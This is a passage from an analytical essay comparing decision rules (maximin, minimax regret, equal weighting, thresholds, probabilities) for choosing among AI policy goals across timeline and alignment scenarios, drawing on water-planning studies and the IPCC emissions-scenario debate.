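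Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the threshold as necessary but not sufficient. The planner finds the goals that meet it in the most cells, drops any that are dominated, and chooses among the rest on other grounds. This removes the weaker version of disclosure. If the planner can divide effort between goals, it also removes disclosure itself, because the mix of nine parts security and one part halt dominates it.

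The repair is simple and seems hard to object to, but it leaves many ties unresolved. With a threshold of 38, disclosure and security both meet it in every scenario, and neither dominates the other. The planner needs another rule to choose between them, and expected value is an obvious candidate.

### Who should set the threshold?

Once the table is finished, whoever picks the threshold can often pick the winner. An analyst who favours disclosure can choose 40, one who favours security can choose 50, and one who favours licensing can choose 75. All three numbers sound reasonable, so the people who score the goals shouldn't set the threshold after they have seen the scores.

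Setting the best threshold takes more information than using one, as Simon shows with the house seller. The lowest price the seller should accept on a given day is what they can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and waiting. Calculating this requires almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of later offers. A seller without this knowledge can start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust. A government can't learn the right threshold for AI policy this way, because it won't see the same transition to advanced AI many times.

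The threshold therefore needs another basis, which could be opportunity cost. If the team working on AI policy could do 30 points of good on another problem, a goal that scores below 30 isn't a good use of its time. This basis suits scores that measure improvement, and the ministry that pays for the team can reasonably set the figure. But at 30, disclosure and security both pass in every scenario, so this standard would narrow the list but not choose between them.

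A threshold for catastrophe, by contrast, depends on what people are willing to risk, and many of the people at risk have no role in the ministry or in any AI company. A company that profits from releasing a system also has a reason to prefer a lower standard. An elected legislature has a better claim to set the threshold, perhaps after public consultation, though it represents only one country.

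It makes more sense to ask legislators about outcomes they can picture than whether 40 or 50 points is good enough, because the numbers mean nothing to them. For the disclosure goal, they might require that a regulator learns of any serious AI incident within days. For the halt goal, they might require that participating countries could detect a large secret training run before it finished. For the overall outcome, they might require that people keep the ability to shut down or replace the most capable systems. Analysts would then have to translate each description into a score and publish their reasoning before counting any passes.

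Sometimes no goal will meet the standard. Simon's decision makers lower their aspirations when satisfactory options are hard to find, which is sensible for someone who needs to sell a house. But a government that lowered its threshold for catastrophe in this way would call a goal satisfactory just because the others were worse. It may still have to choose the least bad goal, but it should report the cells where that goal fails so that people keep looking for a better one.

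## When the rules agree and what makes them part

With the same 16 scores, licensing ranks first under equal weighting, disclosure under maximin, and security under both minimax regret and a threshold of 50. The planner can't settle the choice by finding a rule that meets every reasonable requirement, because the usual requirements conflict, and any rule that treats all cells alike must break at least one.

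### Milnor's requirements

The mathematician John Milnor compared equal weighting, maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret for this problem in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a study for RAND. A game against nature is a decision whose result depends on a state of the world that nobody chooses. Milnor published the work in 1954 as a chapter in the book *Decision Processes*. Suppes (1955) reported in a review of the book that none of the four rules had every property that Milnor listed as desirable.

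All four rules rank all the goals without cycles, treat every cell alike, and put a goal above any other that scores lower in every cell. They differ on four further requirements.

| Requirement | Rules that break it |
|---|---|
| Adding a goal to the list doesn't change the order of the others | Minimax regret |
| Adding the same amount to every goal's score in one cell doesn't change the order | Maximin, Hurwicz |
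| Splitting a cell into two with identical scores doesn't change the order | Equal weighting |
| If two goals rank equally, an even mix of them ranks at least as high | Hurwicz |

Hurwicz's rule breaks the requirement about mixes. Suppose one goal scores 100, 0 and 0 in three cells and another scores 0, 100 and 0. With α at 0.5, both have a value of 50. An even mix scores 50, 50 and 0, so its value is only 25.

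No rule could meet the whole list. Suppose the only possible scenarios are short timelines with harder alignment and long timelines with easier alignment. Licensing scores 15 in the first and 95 in the second, and security scores 38 in the first and 65 in the second.

1. Add 54 to both goals' scores under short timelines with harder alignment. Licensing now has 69 and 95, and security has 92 and 65. Adding the same amount to both can't change their order.
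2. Put a new goal on the list that scores 95 and 69. It beats security in both cells, so it must rank above security.
3. The new goal has licensing's scores with the cells swapped. A planner who treats the cells alike must rank it equal to licensing.
4. Licensing therefore ranks above security. This must still hold after the planner removes the new goal and the extra 54 points.

Equal weighting gives the same order, with averages of 55 for licensing and 51.5 for security, while maximin gives the opposite order. Milnor proved that, for any number of cells, equal weighting is the only rule that has the basic properties and whose ranking is unaffected by both extra goals and equal additions. But equal weighting is sensitive to splitting, so no rule can meet every requirement.

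A planner can avoid the conflict by not treating the cells alike. Expected value with stated weights meets all the other requirements, including the one about splitting, as long as the two new cells' weights add up to the old cell's weight. The conflict therefore applies to planners who have no view about which cells are more likely, or who have one but prefer not to use it.

### Is sensitivity to splitting a fatal flaw?

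The economist Ken Binmore thinks that sensitivity to splitting states of nature rules out equal weighting. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that this objection would also rule out every other plausible rule for choosing without probabilities, because they are all sensitive to splitting.

The proof uses only scores of 1 and 2. Suppose goal A scores 2 and 1 in two cells, and goal B scores 1 and 2. A planner who treats the cells alike ranks them equally. Now split the second cell, so that A has 2, 1, 1 and B has 1, 2, 2. If splitting a cell doesn't affect the ranking, A and B still rank equally. Add goal C, with 2, 2, 1. C has the same scores as B in a different order, so it ranks equally with B and so with A. But C is at least as good as A in every cell and better in one, so it should rank higher.

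Maximin and Hurwicz's rule avoid the contradiction only by ranking A and C equally, even though C dominates A. Minimax regret can also rank a dominated goal equal to the one that dominates it, and it is also menu-dependent. A maximin planner who breaks ties by comparing the next-worst cells ranks C above A, but the result then depends on splitting.

This helps equal weighting less than it seems to. With that tie-break, splitting a cell can affect only goals whose lowest scores are equal, whereas under equal weighting it can overturn a clear lead. A maximin planner can also drop dominated goals before applying the rule. The ranking is still inconsistent, because A ties with B and B ties with C while C beats A, but the planner never has to choose a dominated goal.

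### Three changes to the example

Milnor's requirements are abstract, but they bear on choices analysts make whenever they build a table, including what scale to use, what baseline to measure from, and how many scenarios to divide the future into.

Replacing every score with its square root keeps all 16 scores in the same order. Equal weighting now favours security over licensing, as in the earlier example of a cautious utility function. Minimax regret switches from security to disclosure, whose largest regret is now 2.68, compared with 2.78 for security. Disclosure still wins under maximin because the lowest score in each row stays in the same cell. Threshold counts don't change if the planner also takes the square root of the threshold.

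These changes of winner are a problem if the scorers meant only to put the results in order, because equal weighting and minimax regret then each pick different winners from two tables that express the same judgment. If the scores are quantities, taking square roots adds the claim that each extra point matters less than the one before, and it's reasonable for a new claim to change the choice.

**Moving a baseline.** Suppose the scorers assumed that companies would take some voluntary precautions under short timelines with harder alignment. They then learn that companies would take none, so the result of inaction is 30 points worse than they assumed. If the outcome under each goal stays the same, each goal's improvement over inaction rises by 30 in that cell. Halt now scores 110 there, so the scale has to extend beyond 100.

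Security's lowest score rises from 38 to 55, while disclosure's rises from 40 to 45, so security replaces disclosure as the maximin choice. Licensing still wins under equal weighting, and security still wins under minimax regret.

Here the switch under maximin is a mistake, because none of the outcomes changed. Scoring overall outcomes would avoid it.

If every outcome in that cell really were 30 points better, a cautious planner could reasonably worry more about the other cells. But the statistician Herman Rubin suggested an argument against changing the choice even then. Suppose a coin flip determines whether the planner's choice will have any effect. On heads, the original table applies. On tails, every goal scores 60 under short timelines with harder alignment and 0 elsewhere. The choice matters only on heads, so the planner should choose as if the coin will land heads, which under maximin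 means disclosure.

But averaging the two tables halves the original scores and adds 30 in one cell. Disclosure's lowest average is 22.5 and security's is 27.5, so a maximin planner who looks at the averages chooses security. The planner is letting a result they can't affect decide between two goals. A pessimist can answer that caution means giving more attention to the worst cell, and that the coin changes which cell is worst. I find Rubin's argument more convincing, but it assumes that the planner is willing to average over the coin.

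**Splitting a cell.** Splitting short timelines with harder alignment into fast and slow takeoff, with each goal keeping its score in both, raises halt's average to 55 and lowers security's to 51.2 and licensing's to 48. Halt therefore replaces licensing as the choice under equal weighting. At a threshold of 70, halt and licensing were tied at two cells each, but halt now passes in three and wins alone. The maximin and minimax regret choices don't change, because each goal's lowest score and largest regret stay the same.

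Splitting the cell for short timelines with easier alignment instead would make security win under equal weighting, as an earlier example showed. An analyst can therefore make licensing, security or halt win without changing any scores, by choosing which cell to split.

Gustafsson suggests counting two states as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. A difference in takeoff speed would qualify, but so would nearly any other difference between two futures, because it would affect the outcome of some possible policy. Gustafsson accepts that this would probably make the number of states explode, and leaves the problem open.

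The table below includes Hurwicz's rule with α at 0.5, under which licensing wins at first.

| Rule | Square roots | Adding 30 in one cell | Splitting a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | Exposed: licensing to security | Safe | Exposed: licensing to halt |
| Expected value with stated weights | Exposed | Safe | Safe if the new cells share the old weight |
| Maximin | Safe | Exposed: disclosure to security | Safe |
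| Minimax regret | Exposed: security to disclosure | Safe | Safe |
| Hurwicz | Exposed: licensing to security | Exposed: licensing to a tie with halt | Safe |
| Threshold | Safe if the threshold changes too | Exposed: at 40, disclosure to a tie with security | Exposed: at 70, a tie to halt |

A rule unaffected by all three kinds of change would be nearly useless. By adding points to whole cells, stretching the scale and subtracting the points again, an analyst can make the gap between two goals in any cell as large or small as they like without changing which goal is ahead there. A rule unaffected by these changes could therefore use only the order of the goals in each cell. If splitting cells didn't affect it either, it couldn't depend on how many cells each goal was ahead in. It would have to rank two goals equally whenever each was ahead in some cell, so it could do no more than check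 for dominance.

### Colours and grades

Filling the table with red, amber and green creates its own problems, though some analysts might prefer colours because they look less precise than numbers. Suppes notes that a measurement's scale is defined by the changes that leave its results intact. With a temperature in degrees Celsius, we can change the zero point and the size of a degree, while with grades we can make any change that keeps the order, including taking square roots.

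Equal weighting and minimax regret therefore don't give a definite answer for grades until someone decides how much better green is than amber, and amber than red. Maximin and threshold rules need only the order of the grades, but amber must mean the same thing in every column.

The boundaries between colours also matter. The table below gives the colours of the original scores under two sets of boundaries, with the cells in the usual order.

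| Goal | Red below 30, green from 60 | Red below 40, green from 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Amber, amber, amber, amber | Amber, amber, amber, amber |
| Halt | Red, green, red, green | Red, green, red, green |
| Licensing | Amber, red, green, green | Red, red, green, green |
| Security | Green, amber, green, amber | Amber, red, amber, amber |

Neither security nor disclosure dominates the other on the original scores. When an analyst converts the scores to colours, security appears to dominate with boundaries at 30 and 60, but disclosure appears to dominate with boundaries at 40 and 70. Using colours can therefore produce a false result even on dominance, the least controversial test in decision theory.

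The first set of boundaries also hides the disagreement between the rules. Security has the highest average under any scoring that ranks green above amber and amber above red. It ties with disclosure under maximin and minimax regret, but wins both ties because it dominates disclosure.

With the second set, the result under equal weighting depends on how many points each color is worth. If red, amber and green are worth 1, 2 and 3, then disclosure, halt and licensing tie. With values of 0, 1 and 3, halt and licensing tie for first. With 0, 2 and 3, disclosure wins alone.

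Analysts who have numerical scores should publish them alongside the colours. If the scorers can give only grades, they should agree on the boundaries before grading, and the planner should use a rule that needs only the order of the grades. Such a rule will produce more ties, but breaking them by averaging the grades would use information that the scorers never gave.

### Agreement in three water problems

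The four-goal example was built to make the rules disagree. McPhail and colleagues compared the rules on three cases from water planning to find out how often they disagree on more realistic problems. They expected two rules to agree more often if the rules convert, select and combine scores in similar ways, and if one option does better than another fairly consistently across scenarios.

Their first case is the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia. They took 72 plans for adding desalination plants, stormwater schemes and household rainwater tanks, and scored each in 125 scenarios by the share of years in which supply would meet demand.

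Researchers tested 19 policies for releasing water from Lake Como in Italy under 28 climate scenarios. The lake's operators want to store snowmelt for farmers to use in summer, but a full lake is more likely to flood the city of Como. The researchers therefore ranked the policies separately on flooding and irrigation.

The last case is an imaginary river modelled on a stretch of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The researchers ranked 11 plans on flood damage and on casualties, using 3,000 scenarios that varied the climate, land use and dike strength.

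Two rules agree on a pair of options when they put the options in the same order. The table gives the share of all pairs on which the rules agreed.

| Case | Maximin and minimax regret | Maximin and equal weighting | Minimax regret and equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, water supply | 46% | 41% | 95% |
| Lake Como, flooding | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Lake Como, irrigation | 90% | 90% | 94% |
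| Rhine model, flood damage | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Rhine model, casualties | 89% | 100% | 89% |

Outside Adelaide, the three rules agree on at least 89% of pairs. In Adelaide, many plans have a reliability of 0% in their worst scenario, meaning supply doesn't meet demand in any year. Maximin considers only that scenario, so it ranks all these plans equally, while minimax regret and equal weighting can rank some above others.

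The study counts a pair as a disagreement if one rule ties the two options and the other doesn't, so the 46% figure doesn't mean that maximin and minimax regret rank more than half of the pairs in opposite orders. Many of the disagreements would probably disappear if maximin planners broke ties by comparing the next-worst scenario. The cell where alignment is impossible caused a similar problem for maximin in the AI example.

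Rules that use similar calculations can still disagree. Maximin and maximax each rank options by a single unconverted score, but maximin takes it from the worst scenario and maximax from the best. As a result, they agreed on only 49% of pairs, both in Adelaide and for flooding at Lake Como.

A high rate of agreement also doesn't mean that two rules rank the same plan first. The 11 plans in the Rhine model make 55 pairs, so 98% agreement means the rules order one pair differently. If that pair is the top two plans, each rule ranks a different plan first.

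In the AI example, maximin and minimax regret agree on four of the six pairs of goals, minimax regret and equal weighting on three, and maximin and equal weighting on only one. These rates are low because in four of the six pairs, each goal is ahead of the other in two cells. Halt does best under short timelines with harder alignment, where licensing does worst, so rules that emphasise different cells rank the two differently.

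The water plans probably have more consistent leads partly because the Adelaide ranking measures reliability and leaves out cost. A desalination plant adds water in both wet and dry futures, and its main drawback is cost. A score that combined reliability and cost might produce more disagreement, since an expensive plant would look wasteful in wet futures but valuable in dry ones.

### Other comparisons

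Some studies have found that the choice of rule matters more than these percentages suggest. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) found that different methods led to substantially different water supply plans for the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. According to McPhail and colleagues, two measures based on regret tended to agree, but switching between regret and thresholds could change the choice significantly.

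The decision rule doesn't explain all the differences in North Carolina, because the researchers also varied how they generated the plans, sampled the futures and identified the most important uncertainties. They recommend a threshold rule in which stakeholders set several performance requirements for things people care about, and planners look for options that meet all the requirements in as many futures as possible.

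Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Is robustness really robust?*, found that performance at Lake Como varied considerably with the measure of robustness. Their finding is compatible with the high agreement in the table above, which comes from the same 19 policies and 28 scenarios. They also included maximax, which disagrees with the other rules much more often, and they looked at how the system performed instead of counting pairs. Two rules can agree on most pairs and still pick policies that perform quite differently.

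Giuliani and Castelletti add that people's attitudes to risk can change after a run of good or bad years. A forecast based on the wrong attitude will mispredict later decisions, and in their study this generally made the system look worse than it would be. They therefore recommend treating the definition of robustness as uncertain. For AI policy, this would mean considering that a government might become much more cautious after a serious accident, whatever rule it uses today.

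In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (2007), Lempert and Collins compared expected utility maximisation, a precautionary principle and a regret-based form of Robust Decision Making. They found that the three approaches gave similar results, but thought that each might suit different audiences and circumstances. By contrast, in a 2015 study of climate policy, Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni compared maximin with two versions of expected utility and found that the choice of rule could greatly affect the trade-offs policymakers face.

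Planners often search for options that do well in ordinary conditions and test only those for robustness, so they can miss the most robust option. Research published in 2025 on two real water systems found that searching for robustness directly could make a significant difference when the scenarios covered a wide range, though this depended on the robustness measure. The list of candidate paths probably also mattered in the 2026 study of 100 climate models.

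### Choosing the scenarios

The choice of scenarios could matter as much as the choice of rule. McPhail, Maier and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (2020), using a model of a town that pollutes a lake. They compared 4,611 strategies for limiting pollution across 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios each. Some sets covered the possible conditions evenly, some clustered around four very different futures, and some ran in a line from the worst conditions to the best.

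Switching from one kind of scenario set to another often changed a strategy's robustness value by more than 10%, but had little effect on the ranking because most strategies rose or fell together. The main exceptions were measures of the shape of the results, and maximax when the researchers scored reliability. Nearly every strategy reached 100% reliability in some favourable scenario, so maximax produced many ties.

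This result is less reassuring for a small AI matrix, because duplicating one of 100 scenarios raises its share of the weight from 1% to about 2%, but splitting one of four cells raises it from 25% to 40%. The researchers also expect their results to be specific to the lake model. In an earlier airport-planning experiment they describe, a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and worse when the range was wide. An AI matrix with timelines of five and ten years could likewise favour different goals from one with timelines of five and forty years.

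### Letting the rules vote

A planner who can't choose a rule might apply several and, for each pair of goals, prefer the one that most rules rank higher. In the example, security beats every other goal this way. It ranks above licensing under maximin and minimax regret, above disclosure under equal weighting and minimax regret, and above halt under all three rules.

But ranking goals by a majority of the rules can produce a cycle. Suppose that, in three cells, goal A scores 15, 70 and 90, goal B scores 60, 70 and 40, and goal C scores 30, 40 and 60.

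| Goal | Average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58.3 | 15 | 45 |
| B | 56.7 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 43.3 | 30 | 30 |

A beats B on average and regret, B beats C on average and lowest score, and C beats A on lowest score and regret, so no goal wins a majority vote against both of the others. The planner also has to defend which rules to include in the vote, because adding another cautious rule makes cautious goals more likely to win.

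Running several rules is still worthwhile and takes little work. The Python package *rapid.robustness.metrics*, based on the 2018 comparison, calculates 11 measures from a single table of scores. Users need to check its settings. For example, the default threshold is 0, so every goal in the AI example would pass in every cell.

### From water systems to AI policy

The water and climate studies help to explain why rules disagree, and their explanations apply to any table of scores, including one for AI policy goals. If one goal is ahead in nearly every scenario, most rules will favour it.

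The percentages don't carry over in the same way, and 90% agreement between rules for a lake in Italy is no reason to expect 90% agreement in an AI matrix. Water planners score their options with simulations that they can check against past rainfall and river flows. There have been no earlier transitions to advanced AI to check scores against, such as the score for licensing under short timelines and harder alignment. The water options are also similar to one another, such as larger or smaller desalination plants, while AI policy goals can work in quite different ways and fail in different futures.

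Climate policy is a closer comparison in some respects, because it also involves possible catastrophes and effects that last for centuries. But climate researchers can compare emissions paths using equations for how carbon warms the planet. There is no similar model of how incident reporting or licensing affects the chance that developers lose control of an AI system, so an AI matrix relies much more on the scorers' judgment.

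Errors in that judgment can easily change the winner in the example. Under equal weighting, security wins if licensing's score in any one cell is 8 points lower. Under maximin, security wins if disclosure's score under short timelines with harder alignment is 3 points lower. Under minimax regret, disclosure wins if security's score in that same cell is 4 points lower. If two scorers differ by 10 points on one of these cells, the planner should report the results for both scores before attributing a disagreement to the choice of rule.

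## Whether probabilities defeat the purpose of scenario analysis

After the scorers fill in the table, the planner has to decide whether to give each cell a probability. The evidence may be too thin to support one. Many scenario planners also think probabilities would spoil the exercise even if the numbers were sensible, because people would prepare for the most likely future and forget the rest. Whether they are right depends on what the scenarios are for.

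### Three uses for scenarios

Scenario planning developed at RAND, where Herman Kahn used it to think about nuclear war, and later at the oil company Shell, under Pierre Wack and then Peter Schwartz. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's 2007 review, *Challenges and Controversies in Scenarios for Climate Change*, describes Shell's method. Planners pick a few fundamental uncertainties and a few ways each could turn out, then build a story around each possibility and add figures where they help. They usually avoid probabilities. Wack saw little value in scenarios that differ in only one number, which he called just "quantification of a clearly recognized uncertainty".

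Stories like these can widen what planners imagine. An official who knows that AGI could come early or late learns little from a chart with two dates, but might learn a lot from working through a week in which a company finds that it can't correct its newest model and has to decide whom to tell.

Probabilities can harm scenario analysis because a busy official will probably skip a scenario labeled 5% likely. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program warns that, even without probabilities, people who receive a high, a middle and a low scenario may ignore the outer two and treat the middle one as a confident forecast. Many developers therefore provide an even number of scenarios. But a team can avoid much of this harm by working through the scenarios before discussing how likely they are.

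Planners also use scenarios to find where a plan fails. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) contrasts two ways of using the same computer sample of many thousands of futures. An analyst can use the sample to make a prediction, by reporting how probable each result is, or to test a plan, by looking for what the futures where it did badly have in common, as in Robust Decision Making.

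The test doesn't require probabilities, and using them to decide which futures to leave out would weaken it. They become useful afterwards, and Lempert and colleagues want the process to end with a small number of probabilities that describe the risks remaining under the chosen plan. The table shows, without probabilities, that licensing does badly under short timelines with harder alignment. Whether to accept that weakness depends partly on how likely that combination is.

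The third use of scenario analysis is to rank options. Probabilities can't defeat that purpose, though bad ones can produce a bad ranking. Expected value requires probabilities, and the other rules replace them with another judgment, such as how much the worst cell should count. A planner who scores four goals in four cells and wants to pick the best goal is ranking options, even if the exercise also has other purposes.

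### The climate dispute

The longest argument about giving scenarios probabilities concerned a matrix much like the AI one. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenarios follow four storylines on two axes: whether the world becomes more global or more regional, and whether it puts economic growth or social and environmental goals first. Emissions in 2100 were about 5 billion tonnes of carbon in one of the main scenarios and about 30 billion in another.

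The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* gave none of its scenarios a probability. It offered no best guess and warned readers against constructing one. Its organisers defended the six main scenarios as "equally sound", but denied that this meant equally likely. The panel's 2001 assessment said, in its section titled *Scenarios*, that probabilities "cannot be rigorously assigned" because nobody can forecast the long-range future of the world.

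From 2001 on, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to scenarios without probabilities. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, argues that politicians have to weigh global warming against housing, security and clean water, and can't do so without probabilities. If scientists won't estimate them, politicians will have to guess what the scientists think. He asked colleagues who opposed probabilities why everyone wasn't working to stop the next ten-kilometre asteroid. The reason is that we know the odds are low, about one in 100 million per year.

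Schneider also polled his audiences. Of the thousands who raised their hands, no more than half a dozen thought the egalitarian, sustainable scenario was more likely than the one with rapid growth and heavy use of fossil fuels. This shows that people will form opinions about likelihood even when scenarios come without probabilities, but it is poor evidence about the future because he framed the choice as one between sharing and personal gain.

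Grubler and Nakicenovic, two of the scenario authors, defended the omission in *Nature*. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely, and that social systems, which drive emissions, are fundamentally different from natural ones. According to the summary by van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008) in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, Schneider answered that scientists often have to estimate probabilities for systems they can't measure, whether social or natural. Pittock, Jones and Mitchell sided with Schneider later in 2001 in a letter to *Nature*, "Probabilities will help us plan for climate change".

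Schneider's prediction that users would supply their own probabilities came true almost at once. The IPCC's 2001 assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. Wigley and Raper's *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* turned that range into probabilities the same year and found both ends very unlikely. According to van Vuuren and colleagues, they did this by treating the emissions scenarios as equally likely, a judgment the organisers had declined to make. Other users counted scenarios or spread the probability evenly across the range.

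Even the people who wrote the IPCC's emissions scenarios found it hard to keep likelihood out of them. *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios* (Schenk and Lensink, 2007) points out that the IPCC report treated its scenarios as equally possible and named none as business as usual. Yet some of the report's writers elsewhere described one storyline as "dynamics as usual".

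This shows that readers still reasoned with probabilities when the experts left them out, though not that the experts' own probabilities would have been good. The panel nevertheless kept its position, and the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) made it part of the definition, under which projections may be probabilistic but scenarios "do not ascribe likelihoods".

The argument returned in January 2020, when Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that a widely used high-emissions scenario was a highly unlikely worst case. They wanted more attention to scenarios with about 3°C of warming and a single set of best-estimate probabilities for all emissions scenarios. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert replied in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* that a single set could give a false sense of certainty. A flood defence may take decades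 to plan and then stand for more than 50 years, so a town that builds only for the likely range of sea-level rise may face very costly changes later.

The two sides disagreed less than it may seem. Lawrence and colleagues agreed that the IPCC should say the high scenario is not among the most likely, which is already a judgment about probability. But they rejected giving each scenario a single agreed probability, and the idea that planners can't act without one.

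*How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025) says that climate scenarios still almost never come with probabilities, and proposes two ways to assign them. One starts from economists' views on how fast the world should cut emissions, then corrects for how far governments have fallen short of that advice. The other assumes as little as possible beyond today's carbon prices and a limit on what societies will spend, set at roughly what they now spend on health care. Both methods give a middle estimate of about 2.75°C of warming by 2100, with a 35–40% chance of more than 3°C.

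The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker support than two independent estimates would provide, because the methods share a climate-economy model, the spending limits and information about actual carbon prices. An AI planner has less information, since there is no market price from which to infer how much effort governments are putting into a hard alignment problem.

As a middle way, Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, suggested combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which apply only if a given scenario is true. Van Vuuren and colleagues then did this for the IPCC's storylines, without giving the storylines themselves probabilities. Economic growth this century is hard to predict, but it is easier to predict if we assume that the world globalises quickly. Using 750 model runs, they estimated that emissions over the century could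 total 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon without climate policy.

An AI planner could likewise estimate the chance of a fast takeoff within each cell, which would make the scores more accurate. But these estimates wouldn't be enough to choose between licensing and a halt, because licensing is better in some cells and a halt is better in others.

### Stories and cells

The defenders of the IPCC's approach were right that it makes little sense to put a probability on a detailed story. Each added detail makes the story less likely to be true. Suppose a story about AI has 20 details, and each has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole story is true is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If the story gives exact figures for every year, the chance is practically zero, as Schneider acknowledged about the emissions scenarios.

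*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a story of this kind. It follows AI development through 2027 with dated events, company revenues and test scores. It is pointless to ask how likely the whole story is to come true. Readers can still use it to think through what a fast takeoff might be like, and they can check its predictions one at a time, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

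A cell such as "short timelines, harder alignment" covers millions of different stories, with different companies, governments and accidents. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program likewise says that a scenario can stand for a "thick slice" of similar futures. The slice can be quite likely even if the story used to illustrate it is unlikely.

The four cells also cover every possibility without overlapping, as long as "long timelines" includes never, so a planner can give them probabilities that add up to 1.

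Many published sets of scenarios don't have this property. The UK government's foresight team chose its first five AI scenarios from 13 combinations that it considered coherent. If a planner gave those five scenarios probabilities that added up to 100%, the other eight combinations would have a probability of zero. Korinek's futures also leave a gap, because they include AGI in about five years and AGI in about twenty, but not AGI in twelve. The planner has to turn the two dates into ranges before giving them probabilities.

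Boundaries between scenarios also have to be clear enough for people to agree on which side a future falls. A ten-year limit is fairly clear once the planner has defined the capability. The line between easier and harder alignment is much less clear because it depends on what counts as an improved version of present methods. One forecaster might count a new training technique as an improvement, and another as a different method. They could then put the chance of harder alignment at 0.3 and 0.6 while expecting the same things to happen.

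Confusing the story with the cell can also distort the scores. Suppose that under short timelines with harder alignment, halt scores 95 if takeoff is fast and 65 if it is slow, and the two are equally likely. Its score for the cell should be 80, but a scorer who has just read a gripping story about a fast takeoff might enter 95. If that cell has a probability of 0.32 and the other cells split the rest equally, this error would raise halt's expected value from 51.7 to 56.5 and move it from third place to first.

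### The case against probabilities

The objection that probabilities defeat the purpose of scenario analysis has several premises, and a planner could accept some of them without the conclusion.

1. Scenario analysis helps only if planners take all the cells seriously and can work from a shared set of futures.
2. Nobody has the evidence for exact probabilities, so the numbers will look more reliable than they are.
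3. Planners will neglect any cell with a small number on it.
4. People who disagree with the numbers will reject the whole analysis.
5. The future depends on choices that people haven't made yet, so it has no fixed probability to estimate.
6. Adding probabilities therefore defeats the purpose of the analysis.

Lempert and colleagues worry about false precision, where people treat any published number as a fact about the world. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called this the fallacy of misplaced concreteness. It does happen, and it is a good reason not to publish a probability of 0.35 on its own. But a planner can use ranges, or words such as "more likely" and "roughly equal". These may be too vague to decide between similar goals, but they can still rule some goals out.

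The scores are also imprecise. Security's 38 and disclosure's 40 are both guesses about a future nobody has seen, and maximin chooses between the two goals based on that two-point difference. It would be odd to accept those scores but reject probabilities only because they are imprecise.

People may well stop thinking about a cell once they see that its probability is small, but maximizing expected value doesn't require this, as the fire extinguisher example showed. Safety regulators and military planners routinely prepare for disasters they think are much less than 1% likely.

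Leaving out probabilities doesn't stop people from neglecting scenarios either. The IPCC gave its 40 scenarios no probabilities, yet most later studies used only two or three of them. The panel had already excluded what it called "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, which opponents of probabilities most want planners to consider.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. If a coastal study includes a scenario with five metres of sea-level rise this century, they may think it much more likely than it is, because it is frightening and they assume the developers had a reason to include it. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program says developers who include such a scenario must tell readers "loudly and consistently" that it has a different status, which is hard to do without mentioning likelihood.

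Lempert and colleagues think decision makers tend to believe the probabilities that suit their values and policies. If so, a ministry that publishes a high probability of harder alignment may persuade only people who already wanted a halt. When experts disagree, there is also no generally accepted way to combine their estimates.

Negotiations over the ozone layer give some support to working without agreed probabilities. In 1984 a scientific assessment compared several models of the upper atmosphere, using a few simple scenarios for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigeration, and for other gases. The models projected very small ozone losses if CFC emissions stayed constant, but large losses if emissions grew by more than about 1% a year. This held across a wide range of assumptions about the other gases, so the negotiators didn't have to agree on those. The result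 helped to break a deadlock that had lasted since the mid-1970s, and in 1987 the Montreal Protocol cut CFCs by half.

But likelihood still mattered. Opponents of controls had argued that further growth in CFCs was highly unlikely, and that claim became much harder to believe when production started rising sharply again in 1983. The choice was also simpler than the one in the AI table, because limits on CFC growth looked sensible whatever happened to the other gases, while the best AI goal changes from cell to cell.

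People who disagree about probabilities can also share a table of scores and apply their own probabilities to it. Licensing may score highest on one reader's estimates and a halt on her colleague's. They can then see that they disagree about how likely the scenarios are, not about what licensing would do.

The probability of a future can depend on people's choices. The planner's own choice is the easier part of this problem. The scenario cells already exclude the goals being tested, so their probabilities stay the same whichever goal the planner picks.

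Other people's reactions are harder to handle, and Dessai and Hulme call them "largely intractable" for prediction. Suppose that when a forecaster publishes a probability f for short timelines with harder alignment, AI companies respond by taking more precautions, so that the real probability becomes 0.6 − 0.6f. A forecast of 0.5 would lower the real probability to 0.3, and a forecast of 0.3 would make it 0.42. A forecast of 0.375 would be correct, because the real probability would then also be 0.375. But nobody knows the actual formula for how companies and governments would respond.

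The U.S. Climate Change Science Program thought forecasts were unlikely to change global emissions much, because a forecast would have to influence its readers strongly and those readers would have to influence the world strongly. Forecasts may affect AI more, since a few companies and governments make many of the important decisions and their leaders read forecasts. The program also asked why a scenario with a probability should change behaviour more than one without. The question is fair, because a vivid story about approaching AGI could start a race between companies even if nobody says how likely it is.

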